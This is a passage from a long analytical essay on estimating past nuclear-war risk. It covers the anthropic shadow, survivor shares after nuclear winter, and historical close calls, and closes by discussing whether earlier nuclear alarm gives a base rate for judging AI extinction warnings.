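The 64 years since the Cuban missile crisis give a similar result. With Q at 0.9, the absence of nuclear war in those years favours an annual risk of 0.1 per cent over Russell's 1963 odds by about 8 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 without the correction. A Q of 0.9 may be too low. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reviews research on what could wipe out humanity and concludes that nuclear war appears unlikely to do so directly, although it would badly weaken our ability to deal with other threats.

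### Counting people instead of worlds

Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that Q doesn't distinguish a world with a thousand survivors from a world with eight billion people. Fewer survivors means fewer observers, so somebody alive today is more likely to live in a world that had no war. Jeff Kaufman put this weak form of the argument in terms of the ratio between the two populations.

One version of the reply borrows from the debate about the constants of physics. If there are a vast number of universes, some will have the constants that life needs, and observers will find themselves only in those. The constants are then no evidence of a designer. Similarly, if there are a vast number of Earths, some will have avoided nuclear war by luck, and most of the people alive now will live on those. A peaceful past would then be little evidence that deterrence works, because most people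 would see one even if deterrence usually failed.

Suppose a hundred Earths would each have eight billion people today without a nuclear war, but half of them had one and now have 1.6 billion people each. That makes 400 billion people on the Earths without a war and 80 billion on the others. A person picked at random from all these Earths has a 5 in 6 chance of living on one that had no war, although only half the Earths had none.

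The survivor share, r, is the number of people alive today in a world that had a nuclear war divided by the number alive in a world that had none. Here it is 0.2. If P is the chance that a war happened, the share of people with no war in their past is

(1 − P) ÷ ((1 − P) + rP)

This is the 2010 model with people counted instead of worlds. If r is only 0.05, most people have no nuclear war in their past unless war struck more than about 95 per cent of worlds.

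The table compares two views of the period since 1945, one in which nuclear war had a 50 per cent chance and one in which it had a 5 per cent chance. The fourth column gives the likelihood ratio in favour of the 5 per cent view. The last column gives results with the same weighting for the 64 years since 1962, on the assumption that no world had more than one nuclear war.

| Survivor share (r) | People with no war in their past, if P = 0.5 | The same, if P = 0.05 | How much this favours P = 0.05 | How much 64 quiet years favour a 0.1% annual risk over Russell's 3.7% |
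|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 1.9 to 1 | about 10 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 56% | 96% | 1.7 to 1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 97% | 1.5 to 1 | 5.9 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 99% | 1.2 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 99.7% | 1.05 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The weighting gives very little support to the most confident alarm. Even with r at 0.2, the 64 years without a war favour an annual risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 26 per cent by more than 40 million to 1. At 26 per cent a year, worlds without a war would be too rare for their larger populations to compensate.

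### What the weighting assumes

Like the full shadow, the weighting applies only if there are many Earths and the observer class is narrow. On a single Earth, everyone alive today shares the same past, so the ratio in favour of the safer view is 1.9 to 1 whether a war would have left 90 per cent of the population alive or 5 per cent.

The reference class has to contain only people alive now. More than a dozen people have lived and died for every person alive today, nearly all of them before any nuclear war could have reduced the population. If the class includes them, a war hardly changes its size, and with r at 0.2 the ratio returns to about 1.85 to 1. SIA gives the full 1.9 to 1.

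A reference class that includes people from every century raises a further problem for the view that a devastating war was almost certain. Suppose that 95 per cent of Earths had a war that left them with 5 per cent of their population. The average Earth would now have fewer than 0.8 billion people, compared with about 1 billion in 1820, so it would be slightly surprising to find yourself living in this century.

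Narrowing the class to people who think about anthropics, as Turchin suggests, strengthens the shadow. If a war killed half the population but nine-tenths of this group, r would be 0.5 for people in general and 0.1 for the group. The ratio would fall from 1.5:1 to about 1.1:1, though the war and the historical record would be the same.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* recounts that Bostrom considered anthropic conclusions scientifically respectable when they do not depend, within limits, on the choice of observer class, and that he rejected the Doomsday Argument for failing this test. The post argues that the anthropic shadow also fails Bostrom's own test.

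The problem also has a geographical version. Suppose two women were born in 1970, one to parents in central Moscow and the other to parents in Wellington, New Zealand. A nuclear war in 1962 would almost certainly have prevented the Muscovite's birth, but perhaps not the New Zealander's. If each counts only people with her own family background, the Muscovite's r is close to zero and the New Zealander's could be close to 1. They could agree on every historical fact and still reach different estimates of how dangerous 1962 was. It seems much better for them to pool what they know and use the ordinary ratio.

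### How many people a war would have left

Even if we accept the weighting, its effect depends on r, and estimates of r have to distinguish deaths from the bombs and their fallout, later deaths from starvation, and the chance that nobody would survive.

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American war plans as a RAND analyst, reported the official figures for the early 1960s in his 2017 memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the White House that their plan for general war would kill 325 million people in the Soviet Union and China within six months. Adding deaths in Eastern Europe, Western Europe and neutral countries near the Soviet bloc brought the total to about 600 million. The world had about 3.1 billion people, so roughly four-fifths would have survived. The figures left out Americans killed by Soviet retaliation, but adding the 50 million deaths from the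 1959 calculation still leaves r at about 0.8.

The minimum death toll that Russell gave Playboy comes to somewhat over half a billion people, or about a sixth of the world's population in 1963. If that is roughly right, the answer is almost the same, with the weighting reducing the evidence against his 1963 odds only from about 10 to 1 to about 9 to 1.

Neither estimate included nuclear winter, which scientists did not describe until the early 1980s. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests far from the fighting. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one team's estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

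That team combined models of climate, crops and fisheries, and assumed that countries would stop trading food. In the table's estimates, people eat half of the grain that now feeds livestock, and the animals still get the rest. The famine column gives the number of people without food at the end of the second year, out of a population of 6.7 billion. I subtracted both kinds of death from the total to get r, so some people may be counted twice.

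| War | Deaths from the bombs | Deaths from famine | r just after the war | How much a quiet past favours P = 0.05 over P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 American war plan | about 600 million | not estimated | 0.8 | 1.7 to 1 |
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 27 million | 255 million | 0.96 | 1.9 to 1 |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 0.6 | 1.6 to 1 |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 0.15 | 1.1 to 1 |

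In the largest war, famine kills about fifteen times as many people as the bombs do. If the bombs were the only cause of death, r would be 0.95 and the weighting would hardly matter. So the case for a substantial shadow depends almost entirely on the famine estimates.

Those estimates depend on politics as well as climate. The same team found that the world could still feed everyone after the 500-weapon war if people ate all the crops now grown for livestock, shared food equally between countries and wasted none at home. Those assumptions are very optimistic, but they would raise r from 0.6 to almost 1. Even after the largest war, Australia could still feed its population, mainly because its wheat harvest would hold up. The worst case in the table is therefore still far from extinction.

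Modellers also disagree about the smoke. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, another group expects fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder consequences. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* points out that researchers have no empirical data on how severe a nuclear winter would be and must rely on climate models. A 2025 report by the US National Academies, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, likewise stresses the uncertainty at each step from burning cities to failed harvests. This literature doesn't support a single value of r, and anything between 0.15 and 0.95 seems defensible for a large war.

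A modern scenario is also an imperfect guide to a Cold War nuclear exchange. The two sides had fewer weapons in 1962 than in the 1980s, when the world's total passed 70,000 warheads, nearly six times the recent number. A war in 1983 could have been worse than the one in the last row.

The number of people alive today would also depend on population growth after the war. If the survivors of a 1962 war had multiplied as fast as the real population did, r would not have changed. If their numbers had grown half a percentage point more slowly each year, an initial r of 0.8 would have fallen to about 0.58 by 2026. After a catastrophe that killed 95 per cent, annual growth one percentage point faster than in the real world would have raised r from 0.05 to only about 0.09.

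The chance of extinction also affects r, because r is an average over all the ways a war could go. Suppose a war had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise leave 80 per cent of the population alive. Then r is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and the ratio is still about 1.7 to 1. The shadow removes most of the evidence only if extinction was very likely or a typical war would have starved most of humanity.

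### The wars we would expect to find

Nuclear wars that leave survivors create another difficulty for people who believe in a strong anthropic shadow. In *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, Taylor reports a point made by Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute. If nuclear war was very likely and people usually survived it and rebuilt, most observers in dangerous worlds would live after a nuclear war and find traces of the mass deaths in their past, but we find no such traces.

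Under the formula, more than half of people have a war in their past whenever P is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + r). That threshold is about 56 per cent when r is 0.8 and about 83 per cent when r is 0.2. Someone who thinks that war was 95 per cent likely and would have left a fifth of the population alive should therefore put the chance of a nuclear war in their past at 79 per cent. The absence of one favours the view that war was 5 per cent likely over theirs by almost 5 to 1, even with the weighting.

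Vassar's point gets stronger if the observer class includes later generations. Survivors would go on having children, and after a few centuries of rebuilding, the people born since the war could easily outnumber those who lived before it, even if the war killed 95 per cent of humanity. This doesn't apply to a war that kills everyone, and it has less force if r is tiny and the world never recovers. But in those cases the argument needs a claim about how deadly nuclear war is, which the weighting can't provide.

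Counting people also answers an objection from *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold*: if our existence explains the absence of a third world war, why were there two? The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the world's population, which gives an r of about 0.97, so almost as many people would live after such a war as if it had killed nobody. Someone who weights by population should therefore not be surprised to find two world wars in our past. By the same reasoning, though, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons should be just as easy to find, since the famine study gives it an r of 0.96.

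### A single bomb

Small nuclear events are the easiest to observe. If one side had used a single weapon in Korea or Vietnam, or if a bomb had exploded by accident in a depot, almost everyone now alive would still be here, so r for such an event is practically 1. Because far more people could have reported it than died in it, an anthropic shadow cannot hide it.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no accident involving nuclear weapons is known to have caused a nuclear explosion. If the chance of an accidental explosion were 5 per cent each year, the probability of 81 years without one would be about 1.6 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would be about 44 per cent. The record is therefore about 28 times as likely at the lower rate.

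A single accidental explosion would have been enough to fulfil Snow's forecast, and his readers would have been alive to hear about it. Anyone defending the forecast can appeal to the condition he attached or to luck, but cannot argue that nobody would have been left to see it come true.

The absence of small nuclear events is also evidence about larger ones. Ćirković and colleagues suggest that extrapolating from smaller impacts, which took no luck to survive, could in principle reduce the bias in the crater record, though they add that it is unclear where the extrapolation should begin. By the same reasoning, a world in which all-out nuclear war was very likely should also have had some limited uses and accidental explosions. A strong shadow would hide the all-out wars but not these smaller events, and none has occurred since 1945.

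This inference assumes that small events can stay small. If any use of a nuclear weapon would lead to all-out war, a world with a single bomb in its past would be a world with a devastating war in its past. "No limited use" and "no all-out war" would then be the same fact, and treating them as two pieces of evidence would count it twice. Escalation also brings back the population weighting. If e is the chance that a use escalates to a war with survivor share r, and a limited use kills too few people to matter, the average survivor share after any use is

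1 − e(1 − r)

The share of people who survive an escalated war, r, is about 0.2 in the worst famine estimates. If a tenth of nuclear uses escalate that far, the average survivor share is 0.92, and the absence of any use favours a 5 per cent chance of use over a 50 per cent chance by 1.8 to 1. If all of them escalate, the average is 0.2 and the ratio falls to 1.2 to 1. The experts' and site users' forecasts are consistent with each other if about one use in four would kill more than 10 million people. Even if every one of those became the worst case in the famine study, the average would be 0.8 and the ratio 1.7 to 1.

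The chance of escalation also depends on who is fighting. The United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan fought enemies that had no nuclear weapons. Neither superpower used one, though neither won. These wars are good evidence that leaders were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when the enemy itself could not retaliate in kind, although a strike might have brought in the other superpower. They are much weaker evidence about a crisis between the superpowers, where commanders on each side might have expected the other to fire first.

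## Close calls as evidence about past danger

A close call is an incident that could have led to nuclear use but did not. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is a single fact that fits many levels of risk. Close calls add detail because they are more common than nuclear wars, and the people involved usually survive to describe what kept an alarm from leading to a launch. Airlines learn from near misses in much the same way, but they also have crashes, so they can work out how many near misses there are for each crash. Nobody knows that ratio for nuclear weapons, and most disputes about close calls are ultimately about it.

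In *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the London institute Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) list thirteen incidents from 1962 to 2002 in which they think misjudgement or escalation nearly led to nuclear use. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) collect a broader set of about 60 incidents and sort them into 14 ways a nuclear war could start. They don't estimate how close any incident came to war, because that is a matter of historical interpretation on which experts disagree, including in the best-known cases.

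### Kennedy's odds and submarine B-59

Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to President Kennedy, reported in 1965 that during the Cuban missile crisis Kennedy had put the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war at "between one out of three and even". This second-hand figure was published after Kennedy's death and concerns war, which might not have become nuclear. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later thought the risk of nuclear escalation might have been as large as one in a hundred. The peaceful outcome is weak evidence about which estimate was more accurate. It had a probability of 50 to 67 per cent on Kennedy's odds and 99 per cent on Bundy's, so it favours Bundy's estimate by at most 2 to 1.

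On 27 October 1962, American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and neither Kennedy nor Bundy knew at the time what was happening on board. According to American deck logs, destroyers dropped practice depth charges as signals and the submarine surfaced that evening. Historians have to piece together what happened on board from recollections that appeared decades later.

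The most famous account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, and appears in the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered an officer to make the nuclear torpedo ready. He then consulted a political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

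Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, placed the danger later, after Savitsky's submarine had surfaced. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, Ketov said in 2012 that Savitsky panicked when American planes flew low overhead with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back. Savitsky's order never reached the torpedo officer.

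In his only known public statement, in 1997, Arkhipov described the lights and the gunfire but not his own part. He said that a commander in that position could have dived by instinct, and that nobody would then have asked whether the planes had been shooting at the submarine or around it.

Peace News, a British pacifist magazine, compares Orlov's account with those of two other officers who were on B-59. It reports that in all three, Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was still submerged, then changed his mind. It adds that he needed the consent of two other senior officers to fire. Baum and colleagues cite another version, in which Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky but the submarine was never close to launching.

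These differences affect estimates of how likely nuclear war was. A safeguard worked if the rule requiring consent stopped the torpedo, but the world was lucky if a blocked stairway did. Even a launch would have been a nuclear attack on warships at sea, which Kennedy and Khrushchev might still have kept from escalating.

### Two accidents and two false alarms

About a month after Snow told his American audience that some of the bombs would certainly go off, a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, on the night of 23 January 1961. One bomb came down by parachute and caught in a tree. The other hit farmland at about 700 miles an hour and broke apart, but its conventional explosives did not detonate. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, reviewed the accident and concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between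 the United States and a major catastrophe. An optimist can reply that engineers had installed the switch to prevent an accidental detonation.

Lewis and colleagues recount that in 1955 a US Army office had already set the acceptable chance of an accidental explosion in the United States at 1 in 100,000 a year for a hydrogen bomb and 1 in 125 a year for an atomic bomb. Over ten years, 1 in 125 comes to about 8 per cent. That was the most risk the office would accept rather than its estimate of the actual risk, and it is far below Snow's certainty. Still, it shows that novelists and peace campaigners weren't the only people who feared an accidental explosion.

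The other accident began on 18 September 1980 in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas. A worker dropped part of a wrench, which fell about 80 feet and pierced the fuel tank of a Titan II missile. At about three the next morning the missile exploded and threw its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead landed a few hundred feet from the entrance gate without detonating.

Lewis and colleagues leave accidents like these off their list because nobody was considering using the weapons. Baum and colleagues include them because a government might mistake an accidental explosion for an attack. So war would have required two unlikely events, an explosion and a mistake about its cause. The mistake seems especially unlikely at Damascus, where the air force had known for hours that the missile was leaking fuel.

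On the night of 25 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the Soviet bunker that received satellite warnings, when his computers reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had passed the warning on as genuine. His superiors could have waited for ground radar, which would have shown nothing, and only the country's leaders could order a launch. But relations between the superpowers were terrible that month because a Soviet fighter had just shot down a South Korean airliner.

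On 25 January 1995, when relations between Russia and the West were much better, scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya, and Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the operators had not been told. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated. Within minutes it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Historians still disagree about whether Yeltsin seriously considered firing.

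### Ten incidents at 25 per cent each

Each of these stories, taken alone, can make a high chance of disaster seem reasonable. In Rationally Speaking's *Humanity on the precipice* (2021), Galef told Ord that her odds were maybe 25 per cent for a lot of the incidents, including the Cuban crisis and Arkhipov's submarine, but that they looked too high once she combined them. This made her doubt her ability to judge such odds, and Ord agreed that very large totals suggest the estimates are going wrong. He added that people have written very little about how to give a probability to a past event when they know how it turned out.

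If ten incidents each had a 25 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was 0.75^10, or about 6 per cent. Either humanity was very lucky or the 25 per cent estimate is too high. The table repeats the calculation for other odds and for the numbers of incidents listed by Lewis and colleagues and by Baum and colleagues.

| Chance of war in each incident | 10 incidents | 13 incidents | 60 incidents |
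|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 2% | about 1 in 31 million |
| 10% | 35% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 60% | 51% | 5% |
| 1% | 90% | 88% | 55% |

Nobody would assign 25 per cent odds to every incident on the longest list, since some were only remotely threatening. But the last column shows how quickly even modest odds become hard to believe when applied to every incident.

In a discussion of Galef's remarks under the forum post *Nuclear war anthropics*, one commenter argues that if either a small miracle or a much greater one could have saved you, you should expect that it was the small one. Ten narrow escapes in a row would be a much greater miracle than Galef overestimating the danger of most of them, which may not be a miracle at all.

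By Bayes's rule, how far a record of close calls without war should lower an estimate of past danger depends on the prior. Ten incidents without war have a probability of 82 per cent if each carried a 2 per cent risk of war, about 14 times their probability if each carried a 25 per cent risk. Somebody who had thought the two figures equally plausible should now give the higher one a probability of about 6 per cent. But somebody who had excellent reasons for the higher figure, and gave it odds of 20 to 1 after reading the archives, should still think it slightly more likely than not, and that the world avoided war through an improbable run of luck.

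Under this rule, a single incident could still have been very dangerous. Suppose the Cuban Missile Crisis had a 40 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war and nine other incidents had a 2 per cent chance each. The chance of getting through all ten is then about 50 per cent, so survival would not be surprising. The record limits the total danger of the ten incidents, but it is very weak evidence of how that danger was divided among them.

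After ten incidents without war, Laplace's rule gives someone who claims no idea of the odds an average chance of war of 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent, per incident. As with the annual risk, the estimate depends partly on the prior. A prior equivalent to one war in twenty imaginary incidents, or 5 per cent, would give about 3 per cent after the same ten incidents.

For ten incidents in the 64 years since 1962, Laplace's rule gives each an 8 per cent chance of leading to war, which comes to an annual risk of about 1.3 per cent. If there were 60 incidents, the estimate for each falls to 1.6 per cent and the annual risk comes to 1.5 per cent, almost the same. Learning only that there were many more close calls than anyone had thought therefore shouldn't alarm people much, because a larger number of incidents without a war also lowers the estimated danger of each one. Evidence about how an incident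 ended, such as Jones's finding about the switch, ought to change their minds.

### Why incidents are not coin tosses

Multiplying 0.75 by itself ten times is valid only if the incidents were independent, like tosses of a coin with known odds, and they were not.

Some of the incidents were parts of one event. Three of the thirteen listed by Lewis and colleagues took place in October 1962, and a fourth, a false warning connected with the spy Oleg Penkovsky, came that November. Kennedy's odds were for the whole crisis, including everything that might go wrong in it. Giving the crisis 25 per cent and B-59 another 25 per cent, as Galef's remark implies, counts much of the same danger twice.

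The incidents also had causes in common, and this matters more. Suppose there was a 75 per cent chance that the people in charge were too cautious ever to fire on an uncertain warning, and a 25 per cent chance that they would fire every time. Each incident, considered alone, then had a 25 per cent chance of ending in war. But anyone who got through the first would get through the rest, so the chance of getting through all ten was 75 per cent. If the incidents had been independent, it would have been 6 per cent. The truth presumably lies between these extremes. If someone's average estimate of the risk per incident is 25 per cent, but they are as unsure as if they had based it on four incidents, one of which ended in war, the chance of getting through ten without war is about 23 per cent.

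An incident can change the odds of later ones. After the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, which should have made the next crisis safer. But tension left over from one incident can also make the next more dangerous. The NATO exercise Able Archer, which some Soviet officials may have mistaken for cover for an attack, began only six weeks after Petrov's false alarm.

Scholars also disagree about which incidents belong together. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), they tend to assume that all nuclear crises share one underlying logic and then disagree about what it is. Some hold that nuclear weapons make leaders less tempted to escalate at every stage. If they are right, 25 per cent is much too high for a confrontation between cautious leaders, but that would not show whether it is too high for a faulty warning system. A single rate of escalation for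 Goldsboro, Serpukhov-15 and the 1999 Kargil fighting between India and Pakistan averages very different kinds of incident.

A 25 per cent chance of a launch often feels right because people imagine only the step at which the incident stopped. A warning from Petrov would have had to convince his commanders, then the general staff, then the leadership. If each had a 30 per cent chance of acting on it, the chance of a launch would have been under 3 per cent. But the steps aren't independent, since a frightened commander makes a frightened leader more likely, so the true figure could be much higher.

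### What gets onto the list

The close calls we know about are not a random sample of dangerous moments, because governments hide many others. The Soviet submarine commanders' draft report on their mission, written for a briefing in Moscow in January 1963, leaves out the incident on B-59, and the National Security Archive says that they tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. Lewis and colleagues warn that their cases may be only a small fraction of the total. They know more about Britain and the United States because those governments release more, and very little about China or North Korea.

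The political scientist Andrew Bennett argues that a more complete list of close calls would help to establish a lower bound on nuclear risk, since the real number is presumably higher than the number in public sources. Such a list would give a lower bound on the number of incidents, but it would give one for the risk of war only if we could judge how dangerous each incident was without relying on the outcome. Journalists and campaigners also retell the frightening version of a story more often than the dull one, so some famous incidents may not have been close calls.

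The list also covers little of the period of early nuclear alarm. Lewis and colleagues' earliest entry is from October 1962. The list omits Russell's example from 1960, when the moon set off a missile warning at a radar in Greenland. Later incidents can show that warning systems and weapons were generally fallible, but they are weak evidence about how dangerous the 1950s were.

Another problem is that close calls are, by definition, incidents that did not lead to nuclear use, so a list of them would contain no wars even if half of all incidents had ended in war. Correcting for this requires counting the nuclear wars since 1945 as well. There have been none, and if a war would have left survivors, nobody could have overlooked one.

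If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, the case resembles Supervolcano, with incidents as eruptions and wars as fatal eruptions. Thomas concluded that survivors can take the frequency of eruptions in their records at face value. By the same argument, the anthropic shadow gives us no reason to think that incidents were more common than the records suggest, although secrecy does. The analogy is imperfect because Thomas's volcano-watcher knows the chance of surviving each eruption and wants to know how often eruptions happen, whereas we know roughly how often nuclear incidents happened and want to know the chance of surviving each one.

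The strong form of the shadow argument gives a strange result when applied to this question. Imagine two worlds with at most one incident a year. In the first, the chance of an incident is 16 per cent a year and none ever leads to war. In the second, the chance is 65 per cent a year and nine incidents in ten kill everyone. In either world, people alive after 64 years would find about ten harmless incidents in their records, so on the strong form they can't use the record to work out which world they live in. Yet the second world had less than one chance in a trillion trillion of lasting that long. An observer on Mars who saw people still alive would conclude at once that this wasn't the second world, and if Thomas is right, the survivors should conclude the same.

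### Luck or sound safeguards

The forum post *How good is humanity at coordination?* describes two common reactions to this history. Some people conclude from the near misses that humans can't be trusted with extremely dangerous technology. Others conclude that humans handle it well, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 or set one off by accident.

Scholars are similarly divided. In a 1990s debate, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war close to zero. Scott Sagan, who had studied accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces, replied that leaders' fear of retaliation doesn't prevent such events or unintended escalation. Lewis and colleagues, who include Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar of luck in nuclear history, take Sagan's side. They conclude that the world has been lucky and point out that individuals prevented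 disaster on several occasions by disobeying protocol or political guidance. This is a serious argument, because a launch that was prevented only when an officer broke the rules is not evidence that the rules work.

Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and judged that none came very close to nuclear use, because the people in charge of the weapons had, with rare exceptions, been careful and responsible. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, thinks it arguable that there has been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

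Part of this dispute is about what counts as luck. If Petrov was cautious because he was unusually level-headed, it was lucky that he was on duty. If most trained officers would have hesitated to start a nuclear war on the word of a computer, his caution was part of the system, even though no manual required it. The record somewhat favours the second view. In incident after incident, different people in different countries chose caution, and widespread reluctance explains this better than repeated luck in who was on duty. Lewis and colleagues accept that the judgements have so far favoured caution, but they ask how long that can last and whether it holds in every country with nuclear weapons. They are right to ask, since most of their cases come from the Cold War superpowers.

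Tertrais's argument looks strongest for the false alarms, where radar and several layers of command remained as checks. It looks weaker for Goldsboro, if Jones was right that only one switch prevented a detonation, and for B-59, where the captain seems to have wanted the torpedo ready and had no contact with Moscow.

The outcomes of the close calls are weak evidence for choosing between moderate versions of the two views. Someone who thinks luck mattered might give each of ten incidents a 5 per cent chance of ending in war, and someone who trusts the safeguards might give 0.5 per cent. Ten incidents without war favour the second estimate by only about 1.6 to 1. Spread over 64 years, the two estimates imply annual risks of about 0.8 and 0.08 per cent, roughly the gap between Hellman and the optimists. Better evidence would have to come from details of what happened during the incidents, some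 of which are still secret. The National Security Archive expects more about B-59 to emerge when Russia declassifies its documents on the submarine mission.

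## Past nuclear alarm as a base rate for AI risk

Sceptics about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite nuclear alarm as a failed prediction of doom. They argue that people have predicted disaster from one technology after another, that the disasters have not come, and that the latest prediction therefore deserves a low prior. This is an argument from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among similar past cases. Here the past cases, called the comparison class, are earlier predictions of doom.

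The argument has well-known supporters. Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has sparked a moral panic. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a public appetite for apocalypse that companies and commentators exploit, and traces fears about automation back to the Luddites. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to fears of coffee, according to algon33's October 2025 blog post *The doomers were right*.

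The economist Jeffrey Miron uses nuclear alarm most directly, in *Will AI Destroy the World?* After listing recent warnings about AI, he writes that "we have heard this before". His first example is the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, chaired by Albert Einstein, which warned in 1946 that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization". Miron concludes that such predictions consistently overestimate harm and underestimate adaptation. But four of his six examples are people who underestimated a new technology, such as the computer executive who saw no reason for anyone to have a computer at home. Those mistakes are, if anything, a reason to take AI more seriously.

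Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, makes a much stronger version of this argument. He dates popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation to the years after the First World War, when people expected ever more powerful weapons to do it. Fear of nuclear weapons came next, followed by overpopulation, pollution and resource exhaustion, global warming, and now AI. Each time, he says, scholars show correctly that an extreme version of the danger would end civilisation. Some of them then argue on weaker grounds that this could happen within a decade or two, and activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. The public loses interest after twenty or thirty years, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

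Landau-Taylor's argument is better than a list of failures because it explains why people would be alarmed whether or not there was a danger. If the public would fear AI in either case, the fear has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence of danger. He thinks each warning should be judged on its technical merits, and he doesn't conclude that AI is safe.

### Who compiles the list

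The blogger Scott Alexander has criticised the coffee comparison, asking why AI should be more like coffee than like the worries that came true. People who warned in the 1930s of another great war, for example, were right. A collection of only failed warnings can't show how often warnings fail.

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) says that people often overestimate the dangers of new technologies, giving nuclear power, trains and bicycles as examples. In a footnote he calls these "just anecdotes" and says he would love to see a thorough study of how often people overreact and how often they underreact.

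A different choice of cases gives a very different rate. The online essay *Memetic Judo #1* includes Will Petillo's list of warnings that relevant experts widely supported. He counts the prediction that population would outgrow the food supply as false, the warnings about the ozone hole and nuclear war as true but averted, and the warning about climate change as probably true if nobody had acted.

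Petillo compiled the list from memory, and counting nuclear war as a true warning assumes what is in dispute. The ozone hole is a better example because scientists measured it, so nobody has to guess whether the danger was real. With nuclear war, nobody can observe what leaders would have done if they had been less afraid. If fear made them more cautious, then the alarm helped prevent the predicted war, and it would be odd to hold the war's absence against the people who raised the alarm. But anyone whose prediction fails can make the same argument, so it needs evidence that the warning changed what people did.

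### Predictions that can come true only once

Extinction warnings are especially hard to judge by their track record. *Memetic Judo #1* points out that a prediction of extinction can be correct only once. Anyone who survives to check such a prediction will find that it was false, even if such predictions are usually well founded.

That is the anthropic shadow argument applied to predictions, and it fails for the same reason. If Thomas is right that survivors can treat their survival as ordinary evidence, then a series of warnings about extinctions that did not happen is evidence that the risks were not very high. The strength of that evidence depends on the content of the warnings.

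Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Miron. The table is based on a hypothetical in which each of the five earlier fears on Landau-Taylor's list was a separate warning of extinction within thirty years, and each warning's odds were exactly right.

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Equivalent annual risk | Chance that one such period passes safely | Chance that all five do |
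|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Hinton's lower figure) | 0.35% | 90% | 59% |
| 20% (Hinton's higher figure) | 0.74% | 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 50% | 3% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 5% | 1 in 3.2 million |

Five safe periods are overwhelming evidence against five warnings of a 95 per cent risk, and strong evidence against five warnings of a 50 per cent risk. But if all five warnings had given Hinton's odds and been correct, humanity's survival would not be surprising.

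After five failed warnings, Laplace's rule of succession gives a sixth a 1 in 7 chance of coming true, or about 14 per cent, which is in the middle of Hinton's range. This doesn't support Hinton's estimate, because the figure depends mostly on the prior built into the rule. A prior equivalent to one true warning in twenty would give 4 per cent. Either way, five failures cannot bring the chance near zero unless it started there.

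### Predictions that survivors could check

Most of the fears on Landau-Taylor's list concerned disasters that many people would have survived, so survivorship bias cannot explain why some of them did not come true. Paul Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* (1968) popularised the idea that overpopulation would lead to mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s. Billions of people would have lived to see this, but it did not happen, so the prediction was wrong.

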